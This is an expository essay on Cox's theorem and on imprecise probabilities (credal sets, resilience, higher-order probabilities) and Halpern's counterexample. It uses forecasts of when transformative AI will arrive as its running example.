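# Cox's theorem and whether imprecise credences are admissible for catastrophe forecasts

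## What it means to give one probability, a range, or a distribution

Cox's theorem, which the physicist Richard Cox published in 1946, states that any numerical measure of plausibility that meets certain consistency requirements can be rescaled into ordinary probability. *The Theory of Fallible Probability and The Dynamics of Degrees of Belief* (2008) cites Cox for the claim that degrees of belief that break the rules of probability are inconsistent. A stronger view, which may seem to follow, is that a rational person has one exact probability for every proposition. A rival tradition, which the statistician Peter Walley developed in detail in a 1991 book, allows a rational person to give a range instead.

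The dispute matters most where evidence is thin. Suppose someone asks a forecaster for the probability that transformative AI (AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did) arrives by the end of 2035. The question is whether she must have one number or may answer "between 20% and 60%". People mean different things by such a range, and under most of those meanings she still has one number.

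### Credences and how they change

A credence is a degree of belief in a proposition, from 0 to 1, that a person uses in making decisions. In the opening chapter of Pettigrew and Weisberg's *The Open Handbook of Formal Epistemology* (2019), Michael Titelbaum sets out the standard view that rational credences obey three axioms. No credence is negative, a logical truth gets credence 1, and when two propositions cannot both be true, the credence that one or the other is true equals the sum of their separate credences. So a forecaster who gives 0.4 to arrival by the end of 2035 has to give 0.6 to no arrival by then.

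Her credence in a hypothesis H on the supposition that E is true is a conditional probability, written P(H | E). It is the share of her credence in E that also goes to H:

P(H | E) = P(H and E) / P(E)

By the same formula with the letters exchanged, P(H and E) equals P(E | H) × P(H). Substituting this gives Bayes' rule:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

In *Imprecise Probabilities*, a chapter of the same handbook, Mahtani describes someone who has credence 0.5 in a hypothesis, credence 0.2 that an experiment will show E, and credence 0.9 in the hypothesis given E. If she then learns E and nothing else, her credence in the hypothesis ought to become 0.9. Her credences also imply that it would fall to 0.32 / 0.8 = 0.4 if she learned not-E, since she gives 0.8 to not-E and 0.32 to not-E and the hypothesis together. The average of the two possible later credences, weighted by the probability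 she gives each result, is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.5, her original credence. She can therefore expect her credence to change, but she cannot expect it to rise or fall on average.

### Four states of mind behind "20% to 60%"

Some forecasters who talk about a wide spread mean a timeline distribution, which is a single probability distribution over arrival dates. A forecaster might put 15% on arrival by the end of 2030, 40% by the end of 2035 and 65% by the end of 2050, and keep 20% for arrival after 2100 or never. She is very unsure of the date, but she still has a single probability of arrival by the end of any given year, such as 40% for 2035. An interval of years that holds most of her probability therefore doesn't imply a range of probabilities.

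Another forecaster is unsure about the probability itself. Say she has three models of AI progress, which give 20%, 40% and 60% for arrival by the end of 2035, and she trusts them with weights of one quarter, one half and one quarter. This is a second-order distribution, a set of probabilities over probabilities, and it collapses to one number:

0.25 × 0.20 + 0.50 × 0.40 + 0.25 × 0.60 = 0.40

Kyburg (2013), in *Higher Order Probabilities*, gives the general form of this sum: a person's first-order probability must equal the expectation of the probabilities she thinks might be correct. By her own weights, a ticket that pays $100 if transformative AI arrives in time is worth $40 to her. If she declared a credence of 30% anyway and sold the ticket for $30, a bettor could buy it at a price she herself considers too low. The same averaging applies to decisions. To find the expected utility of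 an act, she multiplies weight by probability by utility for every model and every state of the world, and adds the results. Grouping the terms by state shows that the weights and the models' probabilities affect the total only through the averaged probability. Any number of further layers of weights would average out in the same way. *The Random Conditional Distribution for Higher-Order Probabilistic Inference* (2019) expresses this in the vocabulary of modern probability theory, where higher-order probabilities are conditional expectations and their average is the plain expectation.

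The weights still do some work, though. Kyburg concedes that there may be a loss of information in looking only at the separate distributions and not at how they combine, and coins show where the information sits. Savage (1972), in *Foundations of Statistics*, points out that someone can be sure that heads has probability 1/2 on the first toss while believing that the penny is a trick one which always falls heads or always falls tails. A milder case comes from Pearl (2013), in *Do We Need Higher-Order Probabilities and, If So, What Do They Mean?*. A disreputable gambler has made a coin, and the bettor gives 80% to its being fair, 10% to a bias of 0.6 towards heads and 10% to a bias of 0.4. Working both cases through Bayes' rule, next to an ordinary coin, gives these figures:

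| Coin | Heads on the first toss | Heads on the second, after one head | Two heads in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, certainly fair | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Pearl's gambler's coin | 0.5 | 0.504 | 0.252 |
| Savage's trick coin (either kind equally likely) | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

The three coins are interchangeable for a single bet on the first toss, but their differences matter once the bettor can learn something or the bet covers several tosses.

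That difference in how far a credence would move is called resilience. A forecaster may say "40%, but with another week of work I would expect to shift by about ten points". If she then adds "so somewhere between 30% and 50%", she is predicting her later credence, and her present credence is still 40%. Pearl holds that being unsure of a probability means having in mind contingencies that are fairly likely and that would, if true, substantially change the assessment. An ordinary probability model already includes these contingencies, so no special notation is needed.

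It is less clear which evidence should count. Pearl discusses a patient at a specialist's clinic who has a 10% chance of gastric cancer. Before the interview the figure is shaky, and after it the same 10% may be firm enough to act on, which the statistician David Spiegelhalter explained by the fact that no further questions would move it much. But suppose the patient flatly refuses to answer anything. Now no questioning will move the figure, and nobody would call it firm on that account. A statement of resilience therefore ought to name the evidence or effort it has in view. (Whether forecasters do better to report resilience than to round their numbers is partly an empirical matter, and forecasting experiments bear on it.)

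The remaining state of mind is the only one that doesn't assign an event a single probability. It is represented by a credal set, which is a set of probability functions with no weights over its members. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares this set to a committee whose members each have precise opinions and which represents the believer only collectively. If the members' probabilities for arrival by the end of 2035 range from 20% to 60%, those two figures are the believer's lower and upper probabilities. For non-arrival, the bounds are 40% and 80%. Kyburg's averaging can't be applied to a credal set because it requires weights.

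If a forecaster turns a range into a distribution by weighting its members equally, because she has no reason to favour any of them, the result depends on the scale she uses. Spread the weight evenly over probabilities from 20% to 60% and the average is 40%. Spread it evenly over the corresponding odds, from 0.25 to 1.5, and the average probability is about 44.5%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a general argument by Chandler that a precise believer who treats equal intervals of a quantity alike cannot also treat equal intervals of its reciprocal alike, though the two describe essentially the same thing. A defender of precise credences can answer that the choice of scale reflects evidence, or that a reasonable person may just choose, but either way the forecaster has to add something the range did not contain.

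A credal set also affects the forecaster's choices. If she can choose between $100 if transformative AI arrives by the end of 2035 and $100 if a fair coin lands heads, the coin bet is worth $50, while the AI bet is worth anything from $20 to $60 depending on which probability in her set is used. She may therefore have no preference, even if a dollar is added to the AI bet. Someone with a precise credence of exactly 50% would be indifferent at first and would prefer the AI bet once the dollar was added. Mark Kaplan, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes this as the difference between indifference, where a person has determined that two things are equally good, and indecision, where she has not.

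The two end points also do not capture everything she believes. Her range for arrival by the end of 2040 might be 30% to 75%, which overlaps with her range for 2035. But every probability function in the set makes arrival by 2040 at least as probable as arrival by 2035, since anything that arrives by 2035 has arrived by 2040. As Mahtani explains, what holds for every function in the set holds for the believer, so she also considers arrival by 2040 at least as probable. A reader could not tell this from the two intervals alone.

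### Ranges as poor measurement, and ranges as judgement

A sceptic will suspect that anyone with such a set has a sharp credence but cannot identify it exactly. Savage, who based his theory of probability on precise preferences, admitted this practical limit. His postulates imply that he can determine his probability that the next president will be a Democrat to any degree of accuracy, but he considered it obvious that he could do so only roughly.

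In *Imprecision and Indeterminacy in Probability Judgment*, Levi complained that Bayesians confuse imprecision in measuring a personal probability, which is compatible with their ideals, with the thesis that the judgement itself ought to be indeterminate, which is not. Most writers now call Levi's "indeterminate" judgements "imprecise", and this is the sense that matters for credal sets. Levi wrote in the same paper that someone may refuse to name a number because of "a very clear and cool judgement" that the evidence would make any number arbitrary.

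The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities* traces the idea back before Levi to John Maynard Keynes, who maintained in 1921 that some pairs of probabilities cannot be compared in size. But Keynes took probability to be a logical relation between propositions, so it is unclear whether he would have accepted sets of credences. I. J. Good, a statistician and wartime codebreaker, held that most subjective probabilities belong only to some interval of values. He is usually read as closer to the sceptic, because he pictured a precise probability function inside a black box, from which a person gets only judgements such as "this is more likely than that". Some of his remarks suggest that he meant the box only as a calculating device.

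### Forbidden, permitted or required

An imprecise credence is admissible if rationality permits it. Classical Bayesians hold that a rational person has a precise credence in every proposition she can entertain, so they consider no imprecise credence admissible. Defenders of imprecise credences all hold that rationality at least sometimes permits them, and some hold that weak evidence requires them.

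Mahtani illustrates the stricter view with the claim, considered well in advance, that it will snow in London on New Year's Day 2026. The philosopher James Joyce holds that a credence should be no sharper than the evidence requires, so on his view it would be irrational to have a credence of exactly 0.35 in that claim. Kaplan likewise objects that a person who always has a determinate number is not giving the evidence its due. A more permissive theorist would allow the 0.35. They also disagree about a coin whose chance of heads is known only to lie between 0.2 and 0.8. Joyce thinks the credence should cover that whole range, while the permissive theorist requires only that it stay within the range. But Joyce allows a credence of exactly 0.5 if we also know that the coin came from a bag in which every coin biased towards heads is matched by one equally biased towards tails.

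Miriam Schoenfield takes a middle position, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports with some doubt. She argues that evidence always supports a precise credence, but that people with limited ability to calculate need not have one. On her view, a forecaster may give a range, though an ideal reasoner would give a single probability.

One case in which a range is reasonable is enough to refute the prohibition on ranges. The requirement to use a range when evidence is weak fails if a precise credence would also be reasonable in even one such case, though ranges could still be permitted. The requirement also looks harder to apply to AI than to coins. The known limits on the coin's chance supply the end points of the range. Nobody has such limits for the arrival of transformative AI by 2035, so a forecaster who believes that her evidence requires a range still has to explain why it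 starts at 20% and not at 15%.

### The arguments for precise probabilities

Cox's theorem is one of several arguments from consistency. Cox starts with plausibility as an undefined notion and requires, among other things, that different ways of calculating the same plausibility give the same result. From these requirements he derives the rules of probability.

The other main arguments are based on betting and accuracy, and one example illustrates both. Suppose a person has credence 0.4 that transformative AI arrives by the end of 2035 and credence 0.5 that it does not, so her credences add up to 0.9 instead of 1. Bruno de Finetti defined a degree of belief as the rate at which a person would bet on the event. By that definition, she will sell a ticket that pays $100 if transformative AI arrives by then for $40, and a ticket that pays $100 if it does not for $50. She takes in $90 and pays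 out $100 whatever happens.

The argument from accuracy depends on how far credences lie from the truth, not on money. One measure is the Brier score, which squares the gap between each credence and 1 (if the proposition is true) or 0 (if it is false) and adds up the results, so a lower score is better. Her score is 0.61 if transformative AI arrives in time and 0.41 if it does not. With credences of 0.45 and 0.55, which, unlike hers, add up to 1, she would have scored 0.605 or 0.405 and so been more accurate in either case.

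These arguments all assume a person who already has one number for each proposition. The bettor has a single price at which she will both buy and sell. The Brier score is calculated from the difference between a credence and the truth value, and Mahtani notes that an imprecise believer has no single credence to use. Cox also represents plausibility by a single real number. If the arguments succeed, they establish which numbers a person may hold together. A forecaster who answers "between 20% and 60%" and means a credal set has not accepted that each proposition gets one number, so anyone who wants to use Cox's theorem against her must first defend that premise.

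## How Cox derives the rules of probability

Cox first gave his argument in *Probability, Frequency, and Reasonable Expectation* (1946), published in the American Journal of Physics, and repeated it in the first part of his book *The Algebra of Probable Inference* (1961). The book begins by comparing probability with the pitch of a staircase, which can be measured as an angle in degrees or as a ratio of rise to run. The choice of scale is arbitrary and doesn't change how steep the stairs are. Cox wanted principles of uncertain reasoning that hold on any scale.

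### What Cox requires

The notation (A | X) means the plausibility of a proposition A given information X. Cox assumes that this plausibility is a real number, and by convention a higher number means more plausible. At this stage, the numbers need not lie between 0 and 1 or obey any addition rule. Logically equivalent propositions, such as "A and B" and "B and A", have the same plausibility.

Cox adds two axioms. One is that the plausibility of A determines the plausibility of not-A on the same information, so there is some function S with

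(not-A | X) = S(A | X)

The other concerns conjunctions. The plausibility of "A and B" depends only on the plausibility of A and the plausibility of B on the further assumption that A is true. So there is some function F with

(A and B | X) = F((A | X), (B | A, X))

Cox supports the axiom for negation by observing that whatever makes a conclusion more probable makes its negation less probable. For conjunction, he compares a run of luck at dice with adding up a bank statement. One unlucky throw ends the run, and one slip in the adding makes the final balance wrong, so success is less likely the longer the run or the statement.

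F uses the plausibility of B given A, not of B alone, because the separate plausibilities of A and B don't determine the plausibility of "A and B". For example, in one toss of a fair coin, heads and tails have the same plausibility, u. If F used the separate plausibilities, "heads and heads" and "heads and tails" would both have plausibility F(u, u). But they must have different plausibilities, because "heads and heads" is equivalent to "heads", while "heads and tails" is impossible.

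Van Horn (2003), in *Constructing a logic of plausible inference*, goes through the alternatives systematically. F might depend on any combination of four quantities: the plausibilities of A, of B, of A given B and of B given A. There are fifteen combinations, or nine if combinations that differ only by swapping A and B count as one. Van Horn rules out five of the nine with examples like the coin. He chooses Cox's from the remaining four because it is the simplest, and admits that he has no completely compelling reason for the choice.

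### The product rule

Cox's example of a chain of uncertain steps is Sir John Mandeville's claim that Noah's Ark can still be seen on Mount Ararat on a clear day. A reader who takes Mandeville's word for this has to believe that he wrote from memory rather than imagination (A), that his memory was sound (B), and that he or his informants had really seen the Ark (C). Let x be the plausibility of A, y the plausibility of B given A, and z the plausibility of C given A and B.

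There are two ways to work out the plausibility of all three together. If we combine B and C first, their joint plausibility given A is F(y, z), and adding A gives F(x, F(y, z)). If we combine A and B first, we get F(x, y), and adding C gives F(F(x, y), z). The proposition is the same in both cases, so

F(x, F(y, z)) = F(F(x, y), z)

This is the associativity equation. It rules out many ways of combining plausibilities, including averaging. With 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8, averaging the last two gives 0.6, and averaging that with 0.2 gives 0.4, while averaging the first two gives 0.3, and averaging that with 0.8 gives 0.55. Multiplication and addition both satisfy the equation.

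Cox finds the general solution by calculus. Let F₁ and F₂ be the rates at which F changes with its first and its second argument, and let G be the ratio F₂/F₁. Differentiating the associativity equation by x and by y, and dividing one result by the other, gives

G(x, F(y, z)) × F₁(y, z) = G(x, y)

Multiplying both sides by G(y, z) gives

G(x, F(y, z)) × F₂(y, z) = G(x, y) × G(y, z)

For a fixed x, the two left-hand sides are the derivatives of a single function, by y in the upper equation and by z in the lower. Differentiating the upper equation by z therefore has to give the same result as differentiating the lower one by y. But z doesn't appear on the right of the upper equation, so that result is zero, and the product G(x, y) × G(y, z) cannot depend on y. This is possible only if G(u, v) has the form a × H(u)/H(v), for some function H and some constant a. Putting that form back and integrating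 gives

C × w(F(y, z)) = w(y) × w(z)ᵃ

where w is a function built from H and C is a constant. Substituting this into the associativity equation shows that a must be 1. The constant C turns out to be the number that stands for certainty, since "A and A" is the same proposition as A. Its value is a convention: people who talk in percentages use 100. With C = 1 the result is the product rule:

w(A and B | X) = w(A | X) × w(B | A, X)

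So F is multiplication after a change of scale. For example, suppose someone measures plausibility with 0 for certainty and increasingly negative numbers for less plausible propositions, and finds the number for "A and B" by adding the number for A to the number for B given A. Addition satisfies the associativity equation, and the exponential function turns these sums into products, so this method is the product rule expressed in logarithms.

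Cox's use of calculus requires a smooth F. Van Horn reports that Cox, in his 1946 article, required F to be twice differentiable and also assumed, without stating it, that F is strictly increasing or strictly decreasing in both arguments. The mathematician János Aczél later proved that the same solution holds for any F that is continuous and strictly increasing. Dupré and Tipler (2006) object even to continuity, arguing that propositions consist of finitely many symbols and so don't form a continuum. They claim to prove the product rule without it.

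The requirement that F be strictly increasing is harder to drop. If F only has to be non-decreasing, it could be the smaller of its two arguments, a rule that is also associative. Then if A has plausibility 0.3, "A and B" has plausibility 0.3 whether the plausibility of B given A is 0.5 or 0.9. No change of scale turns this rule into multiplication. Van Horn thinks many people would want "A and B" to become more plausible when B does, but he notes that others disagree, so here Cox's result depends on an intuition that some people lack. The derivation also assumes that the associativity equation holds for all values of x, y and z, but the computer scientist Joseph Halpern showed that this can fail in a problem with few propositions.

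### Negation and the sum rule

From here on, S acts on the rescaled plausibilities w. Since not-not-A is A, applying S twice must return the original number, so S(S(x)) = x. Many functions satisfy this equation, so Cox needs another. He derives it as he derived the associativity equation, by calculating one plausibility in two ways.

Let A be "transformative AI arrives by the end of 2035" and B be "transformative AI arrives by the end of 2040", so A implies B. Let y be the rescaled plausibility of not-A and z that of B. The proposition "B and not-A" then means that transformative AI arrives between 2036 and 2040.

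To find the plausibility of "B and not-A", we multiply z, the plausibility of B, by the plausibility of not-A given B. "A and B" is the same as A here, and A has plausibility S(y), so by the product rule A given B has plausibility S(y)/z. Not-A given B then has plausibility S(S(y)/z), and "B and not-A" has plausibility z × S(S(y)/z).

Starting instead from not-A, whose plausibility is y, we need the plausibility of B given not-A. If nothing has arrived by 2040 then nothing has arrived by 2035, so not-B given not-A has plausibility S(z)/y, and B given not-A has S(S(z)/y). The two calculations have to agree:

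z × S(S(y)/z) = y × S(S(z)/y)

Cox again differentiates, this time by y, by z and by both, and eliminates y and z to reach an ordinary differential equation for S. Its solutions have the form S(x)ᵐ = a × xᵐ + b. The equation above holds only if b = a², and the rule that two negations cancel then requires a = −1. That leaves

xᵐ + S(x)ᵐ = 1

Substitution confirms the solution. With S(y)ᵐ = 1 − yᵐ, the left side of the two-way equation, raised to the power m, equals zᵐ + yᵐ − 1. The right side is the left side with y and z swapped, which doesn't change this expression, so the two sides are equal. Van Horn assumes less smoothness at this step in his version of the theorem. He requires only that S never increase, and he derives its continuity from the other requirements.

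The number m depends on the scale a person happens to use, and one can read it off from any proposition that she finds exactly as plausible as its negation. If that proposition has the value h, then 2hᵐ = 1, so hᵐ is one half. Now define P as w raised to the power m. The product rule survives, because one can raise both of its sides to any power, and the rule for negation becomes the familiar one:

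P(A | X) + P(not-A | X) = 1

The rule for "or" follows. "A or B" is the negation of "not-A and not-B", so its probability is 1 − P(not-A and not-B | X). The product and negation rules together imply that the probability of any proposition splits exactly into the part where a further proposition holds and the part where it does not. Splitting not-A by B, and then B by A, gives

P(A or B | X) = P(A | X) + P(B | X) − P(A and B | X)

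If A and B cannot both be true, the last term is zero and the probabilities add. This is the third axiom in Titelbaum's list, and Cox has derived it from requirements that do not involve addition. In the standard account, the ratio formula is the definition of conditional probability, but Cox starts from plausibilities on given information and gets the formula by rearranging his product rule.

Bayes' rule then follows as before, since "H and E" is the same proposition as "E and H".

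### The same beliefs on another scale

Mathematicians describe a system that meets Cox's requirements as isomorphic to probability. The word means that some change of scale turns the system's numbers into probabilities, with nothing lost in either direction. It does not mean that the numbers already are probabilities. Suppose a forecaster's plausibilities are the squares of the probabilities in this table:

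| Proposition | Probability | Squared probability |
|---|---|---|
| Transformative AI arrives by the end of 2035 | 0.4 | 0.16 |
| It arrives by the end of 2030, given that it arrives by the end of 2035 | 0.25 | 0.0625 |
| It arrives by the end of 2030 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| It arrives from 2031 to 2035 | 0.3 | 0.09 |
| It does not arrive by the end of 2035 | 0.6 | 0.36 |

Her numbers obey the ordinary product rule, since 0.16 × 0.0625 = 0.01. They do not obey the ordinary rule for negation: 0.16 and 0.36 add up to 0.52. Her rule is

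S(x) = (1 − √x)²

which turns 0.16 into (1 − 0.4)² = 0.36, as it should. This is Cox's solution with m = ½. For propositions that exclude each other she adds the square roots and squares the result: (0.1 + 0.3)² = 0.16.

Suppose a reasoner reports the square of each probability. Anyone who knows her scale can recover the probabilities by taking square roots. She ranks all propositions in the same order as a colleague who uses ordinary probabilities, and if both learn the same thing, her numbers are still the squares of her colleague's. Cox lists the square among the scales that would serve equally well, and he sets the exponent to 1 because that is more convenient. A counterexample to the theorem would therefore need numbers that no change of scale can turn into probabilities, and it is not enough to find a consistent reasoner whose numbers don't add up to 1.

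### Jaynes's robot and de Finetti's bettor

Cox's argument owes much of its fame to the physicist E. T. Jaynes. Jaynes (2003), in *Probability Theory*, presents it as a problem of design. He imagines a robot that has to reason from incomplete information, and he lists what its designers would want. He calls the items desiderata, not axioms, because they state goals and do not assert that anything is true:

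- (I) Real numbers represent degrees of plausibility.
- (II) The robot's reasoning agrees qualitatively with common sense. If new information makes A more plausible and leaves B given A as plausible as before, then "A and B" must not become less plausible and not-A must become less plausible. Very small changes in plausibility have only very small effects.
- (IIIa) If the robot can reach a conclusion in more than one way, every way leads to the same result.
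- (IIIb) The robot uses all the relevant evidence it has.
- (IIIc) The robot gives equal plausibilities in two problems if its knowledge is the same in both, apart from the names of the propositions.

The associativity equation and the equation for S both come from desideratum IIIa. Jaynes claims that the five conditions "uniquely determine the rules by which our robot must reason", and that these rules reduce to deductive logic when everything is certain. In this sense he regards probability theory as the only extension of logic to uncertain propositions.

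One of his examples shows how the extension works. If it is going to rain by ten o'clock, the sky will cloud over first. Rain cannot be deduced from clouds, but common sense suggests that clouds are evidence of it. The probability of clouds given rain is 1, so by Bayes' rule the probability of rain given clouds is the probability of rain divided by the probability of clouds. If the robot initially assigns a probability of 0.3 to rain and 0.6 to clouds, it raises its probability of rain to 0.5 when it sees clouds. If it had already been certain of clouds, seeing them would have left its probability of rain at 0.3.

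The claim of uniqueness depends on how well "common sense" justifies the exact conditions on F and S. A robot that gives a conjunction the same plausibility as its less plausible part can satisfy much of Jaynes's list without using probability. Jaynes also claims less about human beings than some who cite him. He requires real numbers partly because the robot must store its plausibilities as some physical quantity, such as a voltage, and he says explicitly that he is not asserting that degrees of plausibility in human minds have a unique numerical measure.

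De Finetti derives the same rules from betting prices. *Cox's Theorem and the Jaynesian Interpretation of Probability* (Terenin and Draper, 2015) describes a version in which a person names prices for bets and an opponent decides whether she buys or sells at those prices. Her prices are probabilities if no combination of bets guarantees the opponent a profit. Cox's argument involves no betting, so it also applies to someone who refuses to bet. But de Finetti's numbers have a fixed meaning that Cox's lack. The forecaster with squared probabilities violates none of Cox's requirements, but if she sold $100 tickets on arrival and non-arrival for $16 and $36, she would take in $52 and have to pay out $100 whatever happened.

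### Starting values, infinite sums and decisions

Cox's rules relate probabilities to one another but do not determine the initial probabilities. Two forecasters can satisfy every requirement even if one gives transformative AI by the end of 2035 a probability of 1% and the other gives it 99%.

Cox concludes that, without any information, every probability is undefined except those of logical truths and contradictions. Some earlier writers had held that a proposition has probability ½ when one knows nothing about it, but Cox shows that this cannot be a general rule. Let A be "someone has drawn the king of spades from a full, shuffled pack" and B "someone has drawn a spade from a full, shuffled pack". By the product rule, P(A) × P(B | A) equals P(B) × P(A | B), so if A and B both had probability ½ on no information, P(B | A) would equal P(A | B). But P(B | A) is 1 and P(A | B) is 1/13.

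Cox thinks exact probabilities are available mainly in games of chance and in statistical work that deliberately imitates them, where the evidence favours no possibility over any other. Elsewhere, in his view, estimating a probability is more like measuring a trail of smoke than counting children on a playground. The smoke has no single true length, so a measurement of it can't be wrong in the way that a count of 37 children is wrong when there are 40. This is close to Levi's distinction between poor measurement and a judgement that is itself indeterminate, although Cox still writes each probability as a number.

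Cox also shows that the rules of probability can give an upper bound when exact values are not available. In his example, someone says that at least three other candidates are more likely than a certain politician to win a nomination, and that even if nominated he would have no better than an even chance of election. Only one person can be nominated, so his chance of nomination is below ¼. His chance of being both nominated and elected is therefore below ⅛.

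Jaynes hoped to fill the gap with desideratum IIIc, which requires possibilities to have equal probabilities if relabelling them leaves the problem unchanged. More elaborate symmetries can determine whole distributions. Van Horn calls the method elegant but notes that it doesn't always give a unique answer, because several distributions qualify when there are too few symmetries and none does when there are too many. The arrival date of transformative AI has no obvious symmetry of this kind.

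The addition rule covers any finite number of mutually exclusive propositions. Modern probability theory usually also assumes countable additivity, which extends the rule to infinite sequences. Without countable additivity, a forecaster could be certain that transformative AI will arrive some day but give probability 0 to its arrival in each individual year. Any finite run of years would then get probability 0, as finite additivity requires, but the infinite series as a whole would get probability 1. Terenin and Draper point out that neither Cox and Jaynes nor de Finetti can exclude this without a further axiom. They add a form of continuity, which requires that if a series of propositions grows towards a limit, as "arrival by year n" grows towards "arrival some day", the probabilities rise to the probability of the limit. The axiom makes no difference to a forecast over a finite list of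 dates.

A more important gap for forecasters is that Cox's theorem doesn't establish how to act on a probability. Cox's requirements don't involve payoffs or preferences, so the rule of maximising expected utility can't follow from them. Van Horn counts the simplicity of that rule as a practical advantage of using one number for each proposition, and Jaynes takes up decision theory separately, many chapters after the derivation. The choice of scale, which Cox could leave to convenience, also affects decisions. If a person gives transformative AI a probability of 0.4 of arriving by the end of 2035, she might be offered either $30 for certain or $100 if it arrives by then. She values the bet at $40 and takes it if she multiplies the payoff by 0.4, but if she multiplies by the squared probability, 0.16, she values it at $16 and takes the $30. One needs premises about preference or betting,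 such as Savage's or de Finetti's, to show that she ought to multiply by 0.4.

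## Halpern's counterexample and the repairs

Cox solves the associativity equation over a continuum of values, but his argument about Mandeville and the Ark establishes the equation only when x, y and z are the plausibilities of three successive steps in one chain of propositions. A person who considers finitely many propositions has finitely many such chains, so the argument constrains F at only finitely many points.

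A single coin toss is an extreme case. "Heads" may have plausibility ½, but once the coin has landed heads, nothing about the toss remains uncertain. No chain contains two uncertain steps, so the toss gives no reason for the equation to hold when x, y and z are all ½.

### Three grades of belief

In 1990, Didier Dubois and Henri Prade described a simple system that assigns numbers to beliefs over a finite set of possibilities but cannot be rescaled into probabilities. Halpern (1999) reports in *A Counterexample to Theorems of Cox and Fine* that their example uses F(x, y) = min(x, y) and S(x) = 1 − x.

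Three degrees of belief are enough to build a case of this kind. Suppose a forecaster distinguishes three possibilities: transformative AI arrives by the end of 2030, from 2031 to 2035, or later or never. She gives 1 to whatever her information makes certain, 0 to whatever it rules out, and ½ to everything else. If her information leaves a proposition open, it also leaves the negation open, so 1 − x works as the rule for negation. The minimum works as the rule for conjunction.

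She gives ½ to arrival by 2030, to arrival by 2035, and to arrival by 2030 given arrival by 2035. If a change of scale turned her ½ into a probability h, the product rule would require h × h = h. Only 0 and 1 satisfy that, and she needs those for the impossible and the certain. She also has no rule that determines the value of "A or B" from the values of A and B, even when A and B are mutually exclusive. Arrival by 2030 and arrival from 2031 to 2035 each get ½, and so does arrival in either period. Arrival by 2030 and its negation also get ½ each, but it is certain that one or the other holds.

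This example doesn't exploit the gap in Cox's argument, because the minimum is associative, and Cox's requirement that F be smooth and strictly increasing excludes it. Halpern showed that even an F that meets this requirement is not enough to guarantee probability.

### Halpern's twelve possibilities

Halpern's example assigns weights to twelve possibilities in four groups of three. Dividing the weights in the ordinary way gives conditional probabilities, but Halpern adjusts the weights in one case. When the believer's information leaves all three members of group 4 open, she moves a small amount, δ × 10¹⁸, from the first member's weight to the second's. Otherwise, she uses the original weights.

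The table gives her plausibilities when she knows only which group contains the truth:

| Group | Weights | First two members | First member, given the first two | First member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3, 2, 6 | 5/11 | 3/5 | 3/11 |
| 2 | 5, 6, 8 (× 10⁴) | 11/19 | 5/11 | 5/19 |
| 3 | 3, 8, 8 (× 10⁸) | 11/19 | 3/11 | 3/19 |
| 4 | 3, 2, 14 (× 10¹⁸) | 5/19 | 3/5 | (3 − δ)/19 |

In each row, F has to turn the third and fourth columns into the fifth. Group 1, for example, requires F(5/11, 3/5) = 3/11. (Halpern writes the arguments of F in the opposite order, which makes no difference because his F is symmetric.)

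Now apply the associativity equation to 11/19, 5/11 and 3/5. If we combine 11/19 and 5/11 first, group 2 gives 5/19, and combining that with 3/5 gives (3 − δ)/19 by group 4. If we combine 5/11 and 3/5 first, group 1 gives 3/11, and combining 11/19 with that gives 3/19 by group 3. An associative F would therefore require

(3 − δ)/19 = 3/19

which is false for any δ above zero. So no associative F fits her beliefs. It follows that no change of scale turns them into probabilities. If one did, we could calculate F by converting two plausibilities to probabilities, multiplying them and converting back, and an F of that form is always associative.

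She avoids contradicting herself because no chain in her domain (the set of possibilities she considers) has the steps 11/19, 5/11 and 3/5. In group 2, a step of 5/11 follows one of 11/19, but it ends at a single possibility, which she cannot divide further, so no step of 3/5 can follow.

On any fixed information, her plausibilities form an ordinary probability distribution, so those of a proposition and its negation add up to 1. Halpern also proves that a single F, infinitely differentiable and strictly increasing for positive arguments, can fit all her conjunctions. She goes wrong only in relating one state of information to another. Given group 4, she assigns 5/19 to the first two members and 3/5 to the first member given those two, but she doesn't assign the product of these numbers to the first member.

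Halpern needs δ to be small enough that it never reverses a comparison based on the original weights, and his weights let us calculate how small that is. Given group 3, its last two members have plausibility 16/19. Given group 4 and the possibility with weight 2 from group 1, the last two members of group 4 have an original plausibility of 16 × 10¹⁸ / (19 × 10¹⁸ + 2), which is just under 16/19. The shift raises this plausibility, which stays under 16/19 only if δ is less than about 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁸. The believer in Halpern's example therefore departs from probability only after the eighteenth decimal place.

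Halpern's example is enough to refute the theorem, but it hardly offers a rival way of reasoning. Halpern conjectures that every system satisfying Cox's assumptions is in some sense close to probability, though he leaves open how to define "close". The example also refutes several later versions of Cox's theorem and, with small changes, a theorem that Terrence Fine published in 1973 about comparisons of the form "A given B is at least as probable as C given D". Fine starts from an ordering rather than numbers, so replacing numbers with comparisons doesn't avoid the problem.

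### Whether Cox had assumed associativity

Halpern presented the counterexample at a conference in 1996. Snow (1998), in *On the Correctness and Reasonableness of Cox's Theorem for Finite Domains*, replied that Cox had made an assumption that rules out the counterexample. In a mailing-list message titled *Cox's Theorem*, Snow (1999) located the assumption on page 6 of the 1946 article, just after the associativity equation, where Cox takes the equation to hold for all values.

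In his reply, *Re: Cox's Theorem*, Halpern (1999) was "embarrassed to admit" that Snow was right about the 1946 article, but he maintained that this affected neither his results nor their interpretation. His example still showed that a list of assumptions was too weak to yield probability, even if Cox's own list was longer.

Halpern answers more fully in a technical note, *Cox's Theorem Revisited*, where he argues that the extra assumption makes the theorem less compelling. Cox's own solution of the equation shows that a smooth F that is associative for all values is multiplication on some scale, whatever it is used for. A person who grants that F is associative and that it determines her credences in conjunctions has therefore already accepted most of the product rule, which Cox had hoped to derive from common sense.

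Associativity is also not enough by itself. Cox's derivation of the rule for negation has the same gap. It uses two equations, one stating that S(S(x)) = x and the other that the two ways of calculating "B and not-A" agree. He applies both to all values, but his argument establishes them only for plausibilities that occur. Halpern finds it hard to see the second as a natural requirement, and says that apart from the logician Jeff Paris, no one writing about the theorem seemed to have mentioned it. In 1978 Cox avoided the problem by assuming the rule he had earlier derived, S(x) = 1 − x.

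In a further message, *counterexample to cox*, Snow (1999) replied that by 1978 Cox no longer needed the disputed assumption, because he explained the rules of probability as relations among variables whose range and density he had made explicit.

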